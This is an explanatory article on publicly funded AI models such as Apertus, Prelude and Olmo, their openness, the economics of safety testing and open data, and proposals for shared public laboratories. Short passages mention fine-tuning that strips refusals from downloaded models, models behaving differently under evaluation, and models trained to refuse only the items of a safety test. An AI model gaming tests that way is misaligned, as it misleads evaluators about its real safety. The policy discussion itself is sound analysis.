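# Publicly funded and public-interest AI models: safety testing and open training data

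## What publicly funded and public-interest AI models are

A public-interest AI model is one that a public body or non-profit organisation builds or pays for with an aim other than profit. It is also publicly funded if most of the money or computing time comes from a state or the European Union. The best-known examples are language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In Switzerland, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre make Apertus. A consortium with an EU grant makes Prelude. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, makes the Olmo family.

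None of these is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. They differ from company models mainly in how much their makers release. A company typically sells access to its model, or at most lets people download it. Some public projects also publish the text the model learned from, the code that trained it and the results of their safety tests. Supporters hope such projects can supply safety evaluations, tools for running them, and training data that anyone may lawfully reuse, all of which companies have little incentive to provide.

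### How a language model is made

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, distinguish a model's architecture from its weights. The architecture is a set of rules that engineers design for passing information through the network, and the weights are the numbers that the network acquires in training. Engineers also call the weights parameters, and measure a model's size by how many it has.

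Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The weights start out roughly random, and the training program runs a huge body of text through the network. At each position the model gives some probability *p* to the token that actually came next, and the program adjusts the weights so that the average of −log *p* falls. This quantity is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows large as *p* approaches 0. The first Apertus models, released in September 2025 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, according to *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, the technical report on Apertus 1.5 (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026).

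This stage produces a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. It may therefore follow a question with an answer or with a list of similar questions, as on an exam paper. It does not reliably refuse any kind of request.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For Apertus 1.5, developers first trained the earlier Apertus models on several trillion more tokens of text, images and sound. Post-training then went roughly as follows. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the models attempted problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. Preference training then used pairs of answers, one better than the other, to shift the models towards the better one. A further stage, for the smaller model only, aligned it with the Apertus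 charter, a public statement of the principles that should guide its behaviour.

The last step is release. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or post them for anyone to download. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, and that anyone with modest resources can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it.

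Before pretraining, developers decide which sources to include, whether to respect websites' opt-outs from AI training, and whether to filter out dangerous material. Apertus's developers respected opt-outs and also removed personal information. Developers do most of the work of teaching a model what to refuse in post-training, using example conversations and preference pairs. They can test a model at any point, but the most important tests of a downloadable model have to come before release. Apertus 1.5's developers tested it with both benchmarks and manual trials, on subjects from weapons to health advice.

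### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Zingg and colleagues sort models by whether the developer publishes the weights, the data and the "pipeline". The pipeline is everything else an outsider needs to understand how the model was made, including at least the code for filtering data, training, post-training and evaluation, with documentation. Their table of models, current as of October 2026, has clear examples at each level.

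Anthropic's Claude is closed. Users exchange text with the company's servers but can't see the model's weights, training data or pipeline. DeepSeek V4, from China, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, but the company keeps its training data and pipeline private. Apertus 1.5 is fully open, with weights, data and pipeline all public. A few models fall in between. Spain's ALIA was released with its weights and pipeline but without its data, while the American company Zyphra published the weights and data of Zamba2 but kept the pipeline private. The table has no notable example of a developer publishing the data or pipeline but withholding the weights.

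The table shows that public models are not consistently more open than company models. Nemotron 3, from the chip maker Nvidia, is at the fully open level, although Nvidia held back some data it had no right to redistribute. Models with a national purpose appear at nearly every level, so a user can infer very little from a national label about what outsiders can inspect. South Korea's HyperCLOVA X THINK is entirely closed. Bulgaria's BgGPT is only open-weight, partly because its makers started from Google's Gemma 2, whose training data Google has not released.

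Developers often overstate how open their models are, so their own claims are not enough to show that a model is open. The OSAI Index, an academic project supported by the Dutch Research Council, checks 14 items for each model, from the base model's training data to the licence. Its entry for the September 2025 version of Apertus lists the training data, the weights from many stages of training and the code as available and well documented. The items missing at that date were a paper describing the system and a packaged version for one popular program that runs models on home computers.

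### The dispute over open data

Nobody argues much about what it means to publish weights. Data is harder, and the word "open" has at least two rival meanings there.

The looser one is the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative issued in October 2024 after a two-year consultation. The Initiative also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, July 2026), an open source AI system is one that anyone may use, study, modify and share without asking permission. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must provide the weights, the code, and information about the data detailed enough for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system. The data can stay private. Systems either pass or fail, with no intermediate grades.

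Zingg and colleagues consider this insufficient. Their definition requires developers to publish the training data from every stage, including the conversations and preference pairs used in post-training and any text that another model generated. They accept a large share of the data, or a list of web addresses precise enough for others to rebuild most of the collection, but they treat the list as the weaker form of release because pages change or disappear and owners can alter their licences.

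A good description of the training data lets a second team gather a similar corpus, but someone has to search the original corpus to find out whether it contains a particular novel or the questions from a public benchmark. If it contains the benchmark questions, the model's score on that benchmark is unreliable.

The case for the looser rule is that some useful text, such as hospital records or a newspaper archive under a restrictive contract, cannot be republished. A strict rule excludes models trained on such text or pushes their makers towards poorer data. Zingg and colleagues accept much of this. They note that owners of proprietary data seldom agree to publication, and that anyone who wants to sue can easily use an open corpus as evidence. The looser definition may well be the fairer test of whether people are free to use and adapt a model, but only the stricter one helps people audit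 a corpus or build on it.

The UN-backed Digital Public Goods Alliance keeps a register of open software, data and AI systems that meet a nine-part standard. Among other things, they must obey the law, avoid harm by design and serve the UN's development goals. A working group that the Alliance ran with UNICEF recommended the Open Source Initiative's pass-or-fail test for models but did not demand the release of all training data. It said developers should release as much as they can. Where they cannot release everything, they can offer an open subset, samples, synthetic data or instructions for controlled access, with enough information for others to replicate the work.

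Stinckwich and colleagues reviewed those recommendations and would prefer to grade openness. They propose the Model Openness Framework, which sorts models into three classes by how many components the developer has released and under what licences. They want it to serve as a shared vocabulary rather than a pass-or-fail test. For sensitive or community-linked data, they suggest a formal route through institutions such as data trusts, which would control access and be accountable for misuse. Their evidence is thin, consisting of a survey of 37 people and interviews with 20, who disagreed about whether AI needs its own definition of a public good. But they also report that, as of 2025, the Alliance had not identified a single AI system that fully met its standard, and they suspect its requirements for data and weights are part of the reason.

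### Early projects

Public-interest language models began with volunteers. EleutherAI formed in 2020 as an online group of researchers who wanted an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. At the end of that year it released The Pile, about 800 gigabytes of mostly English text from 22 sources, which became a standard corpus for pretraining. The Pile also contained a large collection of pirated books, which its host took down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish rights group. The company Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, a workshop of more than a thousand researchers. France gave BigScience time on a public supercomputer, and in 2022 the workshop released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that covered 46 human languages. BigScience also assembled BLOOM's training corpus, ROOTS, which was about 1.6 terabytes, and published a large part of it. BLOOM's licence prohibits a list of harmful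 uses, so the model would not meet the Open Source Initiative's criteria today. In 2023 EleutherAI, by then a non-profit institute, released Pythia, a suite of models of different sizes trained the same way. It also published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at many points in training, so that researchers could watch abilities appear.

### Who pays and who decides

Current projects differ mainly in who funds them and who sets their aims. Academics make most of the decisions in Apertus. Its three leads work at ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal universities, and its models were trained on Alps, a machine at the national supercomputing centre. Xu and colleagues describe the project's purpose as giving other developers a foundation to build on and keeping the skill of making such models inside research institutions. They concede that fully open models are still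 less capable than open-weight ones.

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of European universities, research organisations, computing centres and companies, funded by the EU's Digital Europe Programme. According to Sedlák, in *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*, Czechs led the development. OpenEuroLLM's stated goals reflect its funder's priorities and include strong models for all the official EU languages, compliance with EU rules, and more published evaluations in those languages, including safety evaluations.

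OpenEuroLLM's first official model, Prelude 9B, came out in the first days of December 2026. It has 9 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens in 36 languages, though roughly 80% of the text is English. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* warns that the model is "not instruction-tuned or safety-aligned yet", meaning that it is a base model still awaiting safety post-training. Cornelißen (2026), in *Prelude 9B*, reports that a dialogue version should follow within weeks and that the consortium was still preparing the data from the last phase of training for publication. Work on a 32-billion-parameter model has begun.

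Ai2 is governed by its own board. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014, and GeekWire reports that an Allen fund still provides much of its money and that Jody Allen sits on the board. Ai2 also has public funding. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded it a combined 152 million dollars for open models. The grant is for science in general, and the NSF said its first uses would include research on new materials, proteins and the core weaknesses of language models.

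Ai2's flagship family is still Olmo 3, released in November 2025 and updated that December. Ai2's newest base models are much smaller. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five of them, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters, as successors to Pythia for researchers with modest equipment. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on a single machine with eight processors, whereas Prelude needed 1,024 processors. Ai2 published 1,707 checkpoints with the models, and a day later it released DR Tulu 2, a fully open model that does research on the web.

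National projects that rely on companies are less consistently open. The Finnish company Silo AI and the University of Turku trained Poro 34B on LUMI, a publicly owned supercomputer. Zingg and colleagues count the model as fully open, though some of its datasets are no longer accessible or have lost their licences. Naver, South Korea's largest search company, developed HyperCLOVA X and offers one version for download but keeps another closed. Under this arrangement, the company controls what outsiders can see, even if the model benefits the country.

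The newest releases from the three projects with recent fully open models, as of early December 2026, are these:

| Project | Backers | Latest release | Published material | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss federal universities and national supercomputing centre | Apertus 1.5 (2026), 8 and 70 billion parameters | Weights, checkpoints, data, code, evaluation tools, charter | Post-trained assistant |
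| OpenEuroLLM | EU, through the Digital Europe Programme | Prelude 9B (December 2026) | Weights, checkpoints, code, logs, test results, data except the last phase | Base model |
| Ai2 | Allen fund, US National Science Foundation, Nvidia | Olmicro (30 November 2026), up to 2.7 billion parameters | Weights, checkpoints, data, code, test results | Base models |
| Ai2 | As above | DR Tulu 2 (1 December 2026), 4 billion parameters | Weights, data, code | Post-trained research agent |

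## The case for public models that include safety work and open data

Supporters of public models usually want a public body to train a capable model, do the safety work on it, and publish the data and methods along with the weights. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) called this "public AI" and left its form open. It could be a chatbot service that the state offers alongside private ones, a national agency similar to a health service, or something like a library, where people can use a variety of models themselves.

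Supporters make four distinct arguments, only some of which are reasons to build a model. First, safety tests, testing tools and clean data are public goods, so markets supply too little of them. Second, a public alternative restrains private suppliers. Third, outsiders cannot check claims about safety without the training data and recipes. Fourth, a public body can accept a delay or a weaker product that a company could not.

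### What supporters propose

The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for such projects, sets three conditions in its white paper. Everyone should have access to essential AI tools, free or at cost. The public should have ultimate control over how those tools develop. The funding should keep the results public permanently, so that no investor can restrict access to them later.

Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, treat publicness as a matter of degree. They look at whether anyone can use and inspect a project (its attributes), whether it serves public goals (its functions), and whether public bodies fund, produce or oversee it (control). The result is a "gradient of publicness" with six levels:

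| Level | What it covers | Example | Attributes | Functions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Components that companies share | PyTorch, a software library from Meta | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 2 | Company platforms with a public purpose | Hugging Face | High | Moderate | Low |
| 3 | Public computing centres | EU AI Factories | Unclear | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
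| 4 | Public datasets, benchmarks and tools | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech | High | Moderate to high | High |
| 5 | Complete public systems that rely on commercial computers | Ai2's OLMo | High | Moderate to high | Low, at least over computing |
| 6 | Complete public systems on public computers | Spain's ALIA | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The top of this scale measures independence from companies more than openness. OLMo ranks below ALIA because Ai2 used Google's computers, even though Ai2 published its training data and ALIA's makers did not. Apertus came out after the white paper, but it would presumably reach the top level, since its team trained it on a public machine.

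The ratings for public datasets and tests, at level 4, match those for complete systems on attributes and functions and are slightly higher on control. Sieker and colleagues still rank complete systems higher because they expect data, models and computers to be worth more together than apart. They may be right, but they offer no measurement of this.

Their main goal is that at least one fully open model, which they call a "capstone model", should always be nearly as capable as the best proprietary systems. It would be permanently open and democratically governed, with funding for both training and operation. Its country of origin would matter less than whether it met open source standards, so one such model could serve many countries.

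Yet the same white paper advises governments not to race the big companies, which it says is unrealistic without far more public computing power, and warns that a state-of-the-art model may soon be obsolete. It recommends small specialised models as a complement. It also leaves out the economics of deployment, so it doesn't establish how close to the frontier a public model needs to be or what keeping it there would cost.

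People with a stake in the outcome wrote most of this literature. Nicholas Vincent and Joshua Tan are co-authors of two of the papers in this section, Tan belongs to the Public AI Network, and several of his other co-authors work at institutions that train public models. Their arguments shouldn't be dismissed for this, but it is worth checking closely what each one establishes.

### Safety tests and clean data as public goods

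Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others and if it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. A published dataset fits this description well, as does a program for running safety tests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carefully cleaned and openly licensed dataset costs 10 million euros to build and is worth 1 million to each of 50 developers. Together they would gain 50 million, or 40 million after costs. But a developer that built it alone would spend 10 million to gain 1 million, so no single developer would build it.

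Fifty developers who each value a dataset at 1 million could split its 10 million cost. Each would pay 200,000 and come out 800,000 ahead. But a developer that stays out while the others pay gains the full million for nothing. Everyone has the same reason to stay out, so the plan may well collapse. In general, if *n* developers each value the dataset at *v* and it costs *C*, it is worth building when *nv* > *C*, but a lone developer will build it only when *v* > *C*. In this example, the market can fail for any *v* between 200,000 and 10 million. A public funder can solve the problem by paying the 10 million and giving the data away.

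This result depends on several assumptions:

- **The builder cannot charge.** If it could sell licences at 500,000 each, 50 customers would bring in 25 million and a company would happily do the work. Companies do sell expert datasets. The argument is therefore stronger for data that must be open to everyone than for data in general.
- **No developer is big enough to act alone.** One that valued the dataset at 15 million would pay for it. It might keep the result private, or publish it, as Nvidia did with most of the data behind Nemotron 3.
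- **The data is worth as much when rivals have it too.** If its main value is an edge over competitors, a dataset that everyone has might be worth only 100,000 to each developer. That makes 5 million in total, which is less than it costs. The public might still gain from better products, but someone would have to show that.
- **The funder picks the right dataset and pays once.** A public agency can spend 10 million on data that nobody wants, and even good data needs upkeep.

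Maintaining tests is a serious problem. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a benchmark as something that wears out. A question no longer helps distinguish the leading models once they all answer it correctly or it has leaked into their training data. Someone has to keep writing harder questions, which takes rarer and more expensive experts as models improve.

Their model also replaces the choice of whether to build with a choice of how much to spend. Let *B* be a benchmark's validity, meaning how well its scores reflect what models can do, *V*(*B*) its value to society, *I* the investment in it and *C*(*I*) the cost of that investment. Society does best by investing until *V*′(*B*) · ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*), the point where a little more investment adds as much value as it costs. A private producer captures only a fraction α of the value, so it stops sooner, where α*V*′(*B*)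 · ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*). In the dataset example, a developer working alone would have an α of 1/50.

The shortfall follows from assuming that α is below 1. The assumption is plausible, but Esposito and Zhang do not measure α, so they cannot say how large the shortfall is. Their data are about how scarce experts are. On micro1, a platform that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation, people doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those doing the easiest quarter. The figures come from micro1, which benefits if clients believe such experts are scarce.

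Unlike a dataset, which does the most good when anyone can download it, a test becomes less useful sooner if its questions are published. Esposito and Zhang would publish the test procedures but keep the questions in current use secret. A test may therefore deserve public money even if it isn't fully open.

Sieker and colleagues want more public money for safety tools such as Inspect, from the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Compl-AI, from ETH Zurich, arguing that software can achieve a lot with modest funding. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend supporting training data in local languages as public infrastructure, along with local evaluation. The public-goods argument is particularly strong for small languages, since few companies would expect to earn back the cost of collecting the text.

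### From a public dataset to a public model

None of this yet justifies a public model, because the 50 developers in the example can use the dataset whether or not the state trains anything on it. If, again with invented numbers, a public model costs a further 100 million and brings benefits worth 80 million, it loses 20 million. A programme that includes both the dataset and the model costs 110 million and yields 130 million, so it looks like a success, but the dataset alone would have produced a surplus of 40 million instead of 20 million. Anyone defending the package has to show that the model's own benefits exceed its additional cost.

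A large model is also a less pure public good than a dataset. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that people need computers and electricity to use such a model. They compare it to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so vast that readers must hire a guide. They therefore want public money for running models as well as training them.

One argument for building a public model, rather than only releasing a dataset, is that companies will capture most of the dataset's value. Sieker and colleagues fear this will happen to public data, and Tan and colleagues say it already happens to datasets and evaluations that volunteers contribute. But the dataset in the example is built solely so that developers will gain from it. It is still fair to object if taxpayers pay for it and a few large firms take the profits, though licence terms or fees might address that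 problem and cost less than a public model.

A better reply is that safety researchers who want to test different choices of data or pretraining have to train a model themselves. Tan and colleagues note that developers make many important safety decisions at these stages, and that these decisions are largely fixed by the time anyone downloads the weights. Vincent and colleagues add that building AI gives public institutions practical experience they can't get by only regulating it. Both points support training some public models, but they don't show that those models must be near the frontier. A small model might be enough for many experiments and would also teach civil servants a good deal.

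### A public alternative to private suppliers

The argument for a capable public model that ordinary people use is about competition. The Public AI Network expects AI companies, like earlier digital platforms, to offer low prices while they gather users, then raise prices or let quality slip once people depend on them. A public service would set a minimum standard of quality and give customers an alternative. The network takes the BBC and the US Postal Service as its examples. Sieker and colleagues describe a similar proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American policy group. The group expects private contractors to charge less if government teams can build AI themselves.

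A public option can hold down a company's prices without being the best product or winning many customers, but it has to be good enough that people would switch to it. Suppose a company's assistant is worth 30 euros a month to a user, while a public one is worth 10 and costs 5. The public assistant would leave the user 5 euros ahead, so the company can charge up to 25 before the user switches. If the public assistant improves until it is worth 20 and still costs 5, the company can charge only up to 15.

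Vincent and colleagues concede that public AI must be competitive or "risk irrelevance". Current usage isn't encouraging. Tan and colleagues report that in January 2026 one of Meta's Llama models had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, while Ai2's similarly sized Olmo 3 had 170,000. But they also report 14 million downloads for CLAP, an audio model from LAION, a non-profit that trained on public supercomputers.

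Companies' open-weight models already give customers an alternative, but Tan and colleagues argue that a public model would add permanence. They cite a press report that Llama 4 would be the last of its line as Meta turned towards closed models, and note that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its coding tool, Qwen Code, in April 2026. Users can keep weights they have already downloaded, but a company has no duty to release the next version.

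The argument from competition is much weaker for safety than for price. Competition pushes companies to improve what customers notice and care about. A user may leave an assistant that gives bad medical advice, but has little reason to leave one that would help a stranger make a weapon, since the harm falls on other people. Some customers will prefer a model that refuses less. A public option could make safe models more available and affordable without making private ones any safer.

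### Checking safety claims

Tan and colleagues argue that external researchers cannot verify safety claims without the training data and post-training methods, because they can only observe what the model produces. Suppose a developer says it removed instructions for growing dangerous viruses from the training data. An outsider can ask the model about viruses, but a refusal or a bad answer could mean either that the knowledge is missing or that post-training has taught the model not to show it. With access to the training data, the outsider could search it for the instructions.

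Company control over access can hinder even tests of behaviour. According to Tan and colleagues, outside testers often can't confirm which version of a model they have, whether it matches the one customers use, or whether it behaves differently under evaluation. The company may monitor their work and can end their access. They cite a four-level scale of audits from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Most current audits are at level 1, which involves limited outside testing, while level 4 would be rigorous enough to support an international treaty. Governments could require level 3 or 4 audits for any project they fund, with guaranteed access and a stored copy of each version.

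Apertus takes the idea furthest. Xu and colleagues say openness should cover weights, data, code, recipes and values. Outsiders can read the team's intended values in the published Apertus charter. Without such a document, it can be hard to tell whether an odd refusal is a mistake or a policy. An organisation that disagrees with the charter can also change it and retrain the model.

"Cannot verify" is too strong as a general claim, because anyone with stable access can measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, whatever its training data. The argument holds for claims about what a model never learned and why it behaves as it does. It also supports access to data more than public ownership, since a law could require companies to show their data to auditors in confidence. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can conflict with safety and suggest varying the amount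 of transparency. An open public model lets people check claims about that model, but not directly check what is in a company's training data. It is also unclear whether people have good reason to trust a fully open model more.

### Freedom to wait

The last argument is that a public body can release a model late, or release a weaker one, because it doesn't depend on sales. The white papers don't quite state this, but it is a natural next step from their claims. The Public AI Network warns that safety may be among the first things firms cut when they need to save money, as AI ethics teams already were. It expects public builders to deliberately leave out some harmful features and to develop careful standards while companies race one another.

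In another invented example, three more months of testing would prevent 100 million euros' worth of harm. Only 10 million of that harm would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but the delay would cost it 60 million in sales. A company that considers only its own losses would release the model now, while a public body that considers everyone's would wait. Waiting may cost the public fairly little, because users can turn to other models in the meantime.

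But if those other models are just as dangerous, delaying the public model prevents very little harm. Delay helps most when the public model would add a danger that people can't already get elsewhere, which is more likely near the frontier than well behind it. The example also assumes that a public body would count everyone's losses, which needs to be checked against evidence of how public and commercial bodies have behaved.

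Safety work also conflicts with the argument from competition. A model that arrives late or does less is worth less to many users, and in the arithmetic above that lets the private supplier charge more. A public body could still do safety work and compete if it kept its model good enough for everyday work and held back only the most dangerous capabilities. Doing both would be much harder with a capstone model kept close to the frontier, where falling a few months behind matters most.

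## Rival views: shared inputs, one large public laboratory, or rules for companies

A government can accept that markets supply too few safety tests and too little clean data and still decide not to train a model. Some writers would fund only the tests and the data. Others say that national models such as Apertus are too weak to matter, and that several countries should build one large laboratory together. Still others would focus on regulating companies, since companies build the most dangerous systems.

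Many proposals for a large public laboratory are mainly about sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use and control AI without depending on foreign companies or governments. Safety is often just one of several other benefits they mention, and a plan can be good for sovereignty while doing little for safety.

### Funding the inputs and leaving models to others

*Stop Funding National Champions, Fund Benchmarks*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, makes the bluntest case for funding tests instead of models. A national champion is a home-grown company or laboratory that a government backs against foreign rivals. The essay cites estimates that training a single frontier model costs 5 to 15 billion dollars, and concludes that a billion-dollar national programme will never catch up. It argues that a country can afford to write the benchmarks that frontier companies try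 to beat.

Companies advertise new models with benchmark scores, and a score impresses people only if researchers respect the benchmark. So once a hard, credible benchmark exists, companies will spend their own money to do well on it. One of the author's examples is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions that cost less than $2 million to build. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on it in January 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 37.5% in February 2026. But models were improving at nearly everything during that time, so the rise doesn't show how much the benchmark contributed.

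The author admits that a leaderboard alone gives a country little control, and so wants to tie benchmarks to the law. In the essay's example for France, paid doctors would write 3,000 medical questions and keep them secret, at a cost of 10 to 20 million dollars plus 2 to 3 million a year. The health authority would then require a minimum score from any AI system sold for clinical decisions. Companies that wanted to sell to French hospitals would have to train their systems to reach that score. A full national programme, with its own institute and three major benchmarks within three years, would cost 100 million dollars over five years.

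Using tests to steer companies works better for useful abilities than for safety. If every company trains hard for the French medical test and passes, France has what it wanted and can write a harder one. But once every model gets full marks on a test of weapons knowledge, the test can no longer tell them apart. The author concedes that this is a crisis for safety testing, though not for steering what models are good at. A company can also train a model to refuse the questions on a safety test without making it refuse similar ones. The author lists extreme risks among the areas countries should cover, but the essay's worked example is medical.

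*What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) comes closest to arguing for selective funding of data. Christoph wants finance ministries to ask how much bargaining power each purchase gives them. Apertus gives Switzerland none because its makers gave it away, so he would count it as spending on research or standards. He expects generic datasets to lose value as models learn from less data. Data keeps its value if it is current, legally usable and hard for others to assemble, as with court archives, health records or recordings of a rarely recorded language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, built a speech dataset of that kind and licenses it on terms that keep the benefits with the community.

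Using a dataset as a bargaining tool is hard to reconcile with treating data as a public good. Its owner can't bargain with it if anyone may download it, but restricting access means it helps fewer developers. A government should decide whether it is paying for bargaining power or open access.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company OpenAI, chose broad access, announcing more than 125 million dollars in grants for health data in September 2026. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) justifies the grants as support for public goods. Three of the funded projects do not need a public language model. OpenADMET will publish datasets and run blind competitions on predicting how the body absorbs and distributes drugs. CTD Commons will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, which companies usually keep private. The University of North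 Carolina will measure hundreds of tumours to help others design personalised cancer vaccines.

Mahajan and Trefethen point to AlphaFold2, the system that transformed the prediction of protein structures. Google DeepMind built the model, but scientists supplied the training data through the Protein Data Bank, an open archive, and the test through CASP, an open competition. This is a strong precedent for funding inputs alone. But researchers can check a predicted protein structure against a laboratory measurement, and they have no comparable way to check whether an assistant is safe. Mahajan and Trefethen also don't argue against public models. They fund inputs instead, and OpenAI is among the companies that could profit from them.

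### A pooled laboratory near the frontier

Supporters of a pooled laboratory agree that small national models can't compete, and conclude that countries should combine their efforts. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) write that spending 30 million dollars on a public model, or 500 million on a data centre, doesn't meaningfully challenge the leading American and Chinese companies. They think national laboratories have powerful computers but lack product skills, risk capital and a reason to work together, and so produce models that hardly anyone uses.

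The proposal is based on Airbus, the aircraft maker that France, Germany and later Britain and Spain built up to compete with American firms. Middle powers such as Canada, Japan and Switzerland would join their existing laboratories and companies in one Public AI Company. The company would pool computers, pretrain the models and sell access through a single service. Each country would then post-train and run its own version, much as national airlines fly the same aircraft.

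Tan and colleagues would start small. Ten people working for three months on existing open models, with about $150,000 worth of computing, could produce a first product. A $2 billion frontier model would come later, if at all, because current open models are good enough to build demand. Tan and colleagues also want milestones, no permanent national quotas and a plan for closing the company if it fails.

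The company would have to win customers, and its leaders would make commercial decisions to suit them. That may well be necessary to build something people use, but the company would have much less freedom than a public body to delay a release.

Proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together, lean more towards research. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes an institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would study how models work and why they fail, scale up promising methods, build applications and develop safer hardware. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, while in-house teams would handle work that needed secrecy. Member states would keep ultimate control, advised by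 two independent expert boards, one on the mission and one on scaling and deployment. The first members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

Petropoulos and colleagues make a better argument about safety than the Airbus proposal does. They note that OpenAI itself had said current safety techniques won't scale to much more powerful systems. If nobody knows how to make such systems reliable, a laboratory that finds out could influence the whole field, even if its products never lead the market. They also see the success of DeepSeek, a comparatively poor Chinese company, as an encouraging sign that the richest developer won't automatically win.

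The blueprint puts the cost at 30 to 35 billion euros over the first three years, which may not be enough. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the same think tank estimated that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would probably take some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, finds that pooled computers in Europe and other middle powers could probably train frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up would probably take far more investment. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having come from, or now working in, countries other than the United States and China, though many of them would have to be persuaded to move home.

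Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* (2026) after the US government used export controls to force the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model. He estimates that a serious attempt would cost roughly 500 billion dollars over four years, including about 65 billion for staff and 80 billion for what he calls bribes to keep the support of voters and regions. He doubts that any coalition will pay, and he rejects cheaper versions that stay a few months behind the frontier. He argues that a weaker model won't protect anybody if the United States cuts off its best ones, and that countries would do better to import those models if it doesn't.

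This argument is strong against a half-sized laboratory built for sovereignty, but much weaker against one built for safety research, since many safety experiments don't need a frontier model. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet* (2026), Patrick Grady cites an even higher estimate of over 800 billion euros in three years for a world-leading European model. He argues that Europe should strengthen open models instead.

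The non-profit LawZero hopes to get round the problem of scale with a different kind of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, launched it in June 2025. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that the non-profit will open a Berlin office and set up dedicated computers in Canada with two data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C.

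Most developers are building agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions. Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, asks whether it is reasonable to make AI increasingly agentic while people don't understand the consequences. His alternative, Scientist AI, would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. It could act as a guardrail for other systems by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical framework for showing that such a system is safe, announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). A proof of this kind applies to a trained system only if the system meets the proof's assumptions.

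Leicht calls LawZero a long shot. He thinks a company with more computers and talent will probably find any better approach first. That would be a serious loss for a country that wanted its own frontier model, but it might be a success for safety, because the guardrail protects people whether LawZero or a company runs it, provided companies choose to use it.

LawZero's independence is harder to judge. It says it chose a non-profit structure to protect itself from market and government pressure. According to Fortune (2026), its early backers included the Gates Foundation and funders concerned with existential risk. Two governments now fund it as well, and Canada's AI minister has welcomed the work as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". If a government wants a national asset and LawZero wants a global public good, they may disagree about what to publish.

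The plans differ enormously in size:

| Plan | What it would build | Who would take part | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus for AI (Tan and colleagues) | Frontier models sold through one service | Middle powers, starting with two to four laboratories | About 150,000 dollars of computing for a first product |
| CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | European states and trusted partners | 30–35 billion euros over three years |
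| Scientist AI (LawZero) | A predictor that can oversee agents | A non-profit, with Canadian and German money | Up to 300 million Canadian dollars |
| The Moonshot (Leicht) | A frontier model | The EU, Canada and Australia first | About 500 billion dollars over four years |

Brundage supports a CERN for AI in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, but says the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that addresses feasibility and the interests of companies and countries.

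### Rules for companies first

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a mid-2026 LessWrong essay, is by a drafter of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for binding international limits on AI. The author thinks AI safety is held back mainly by a lack of enforcement and political will, and that more research won't supply either.

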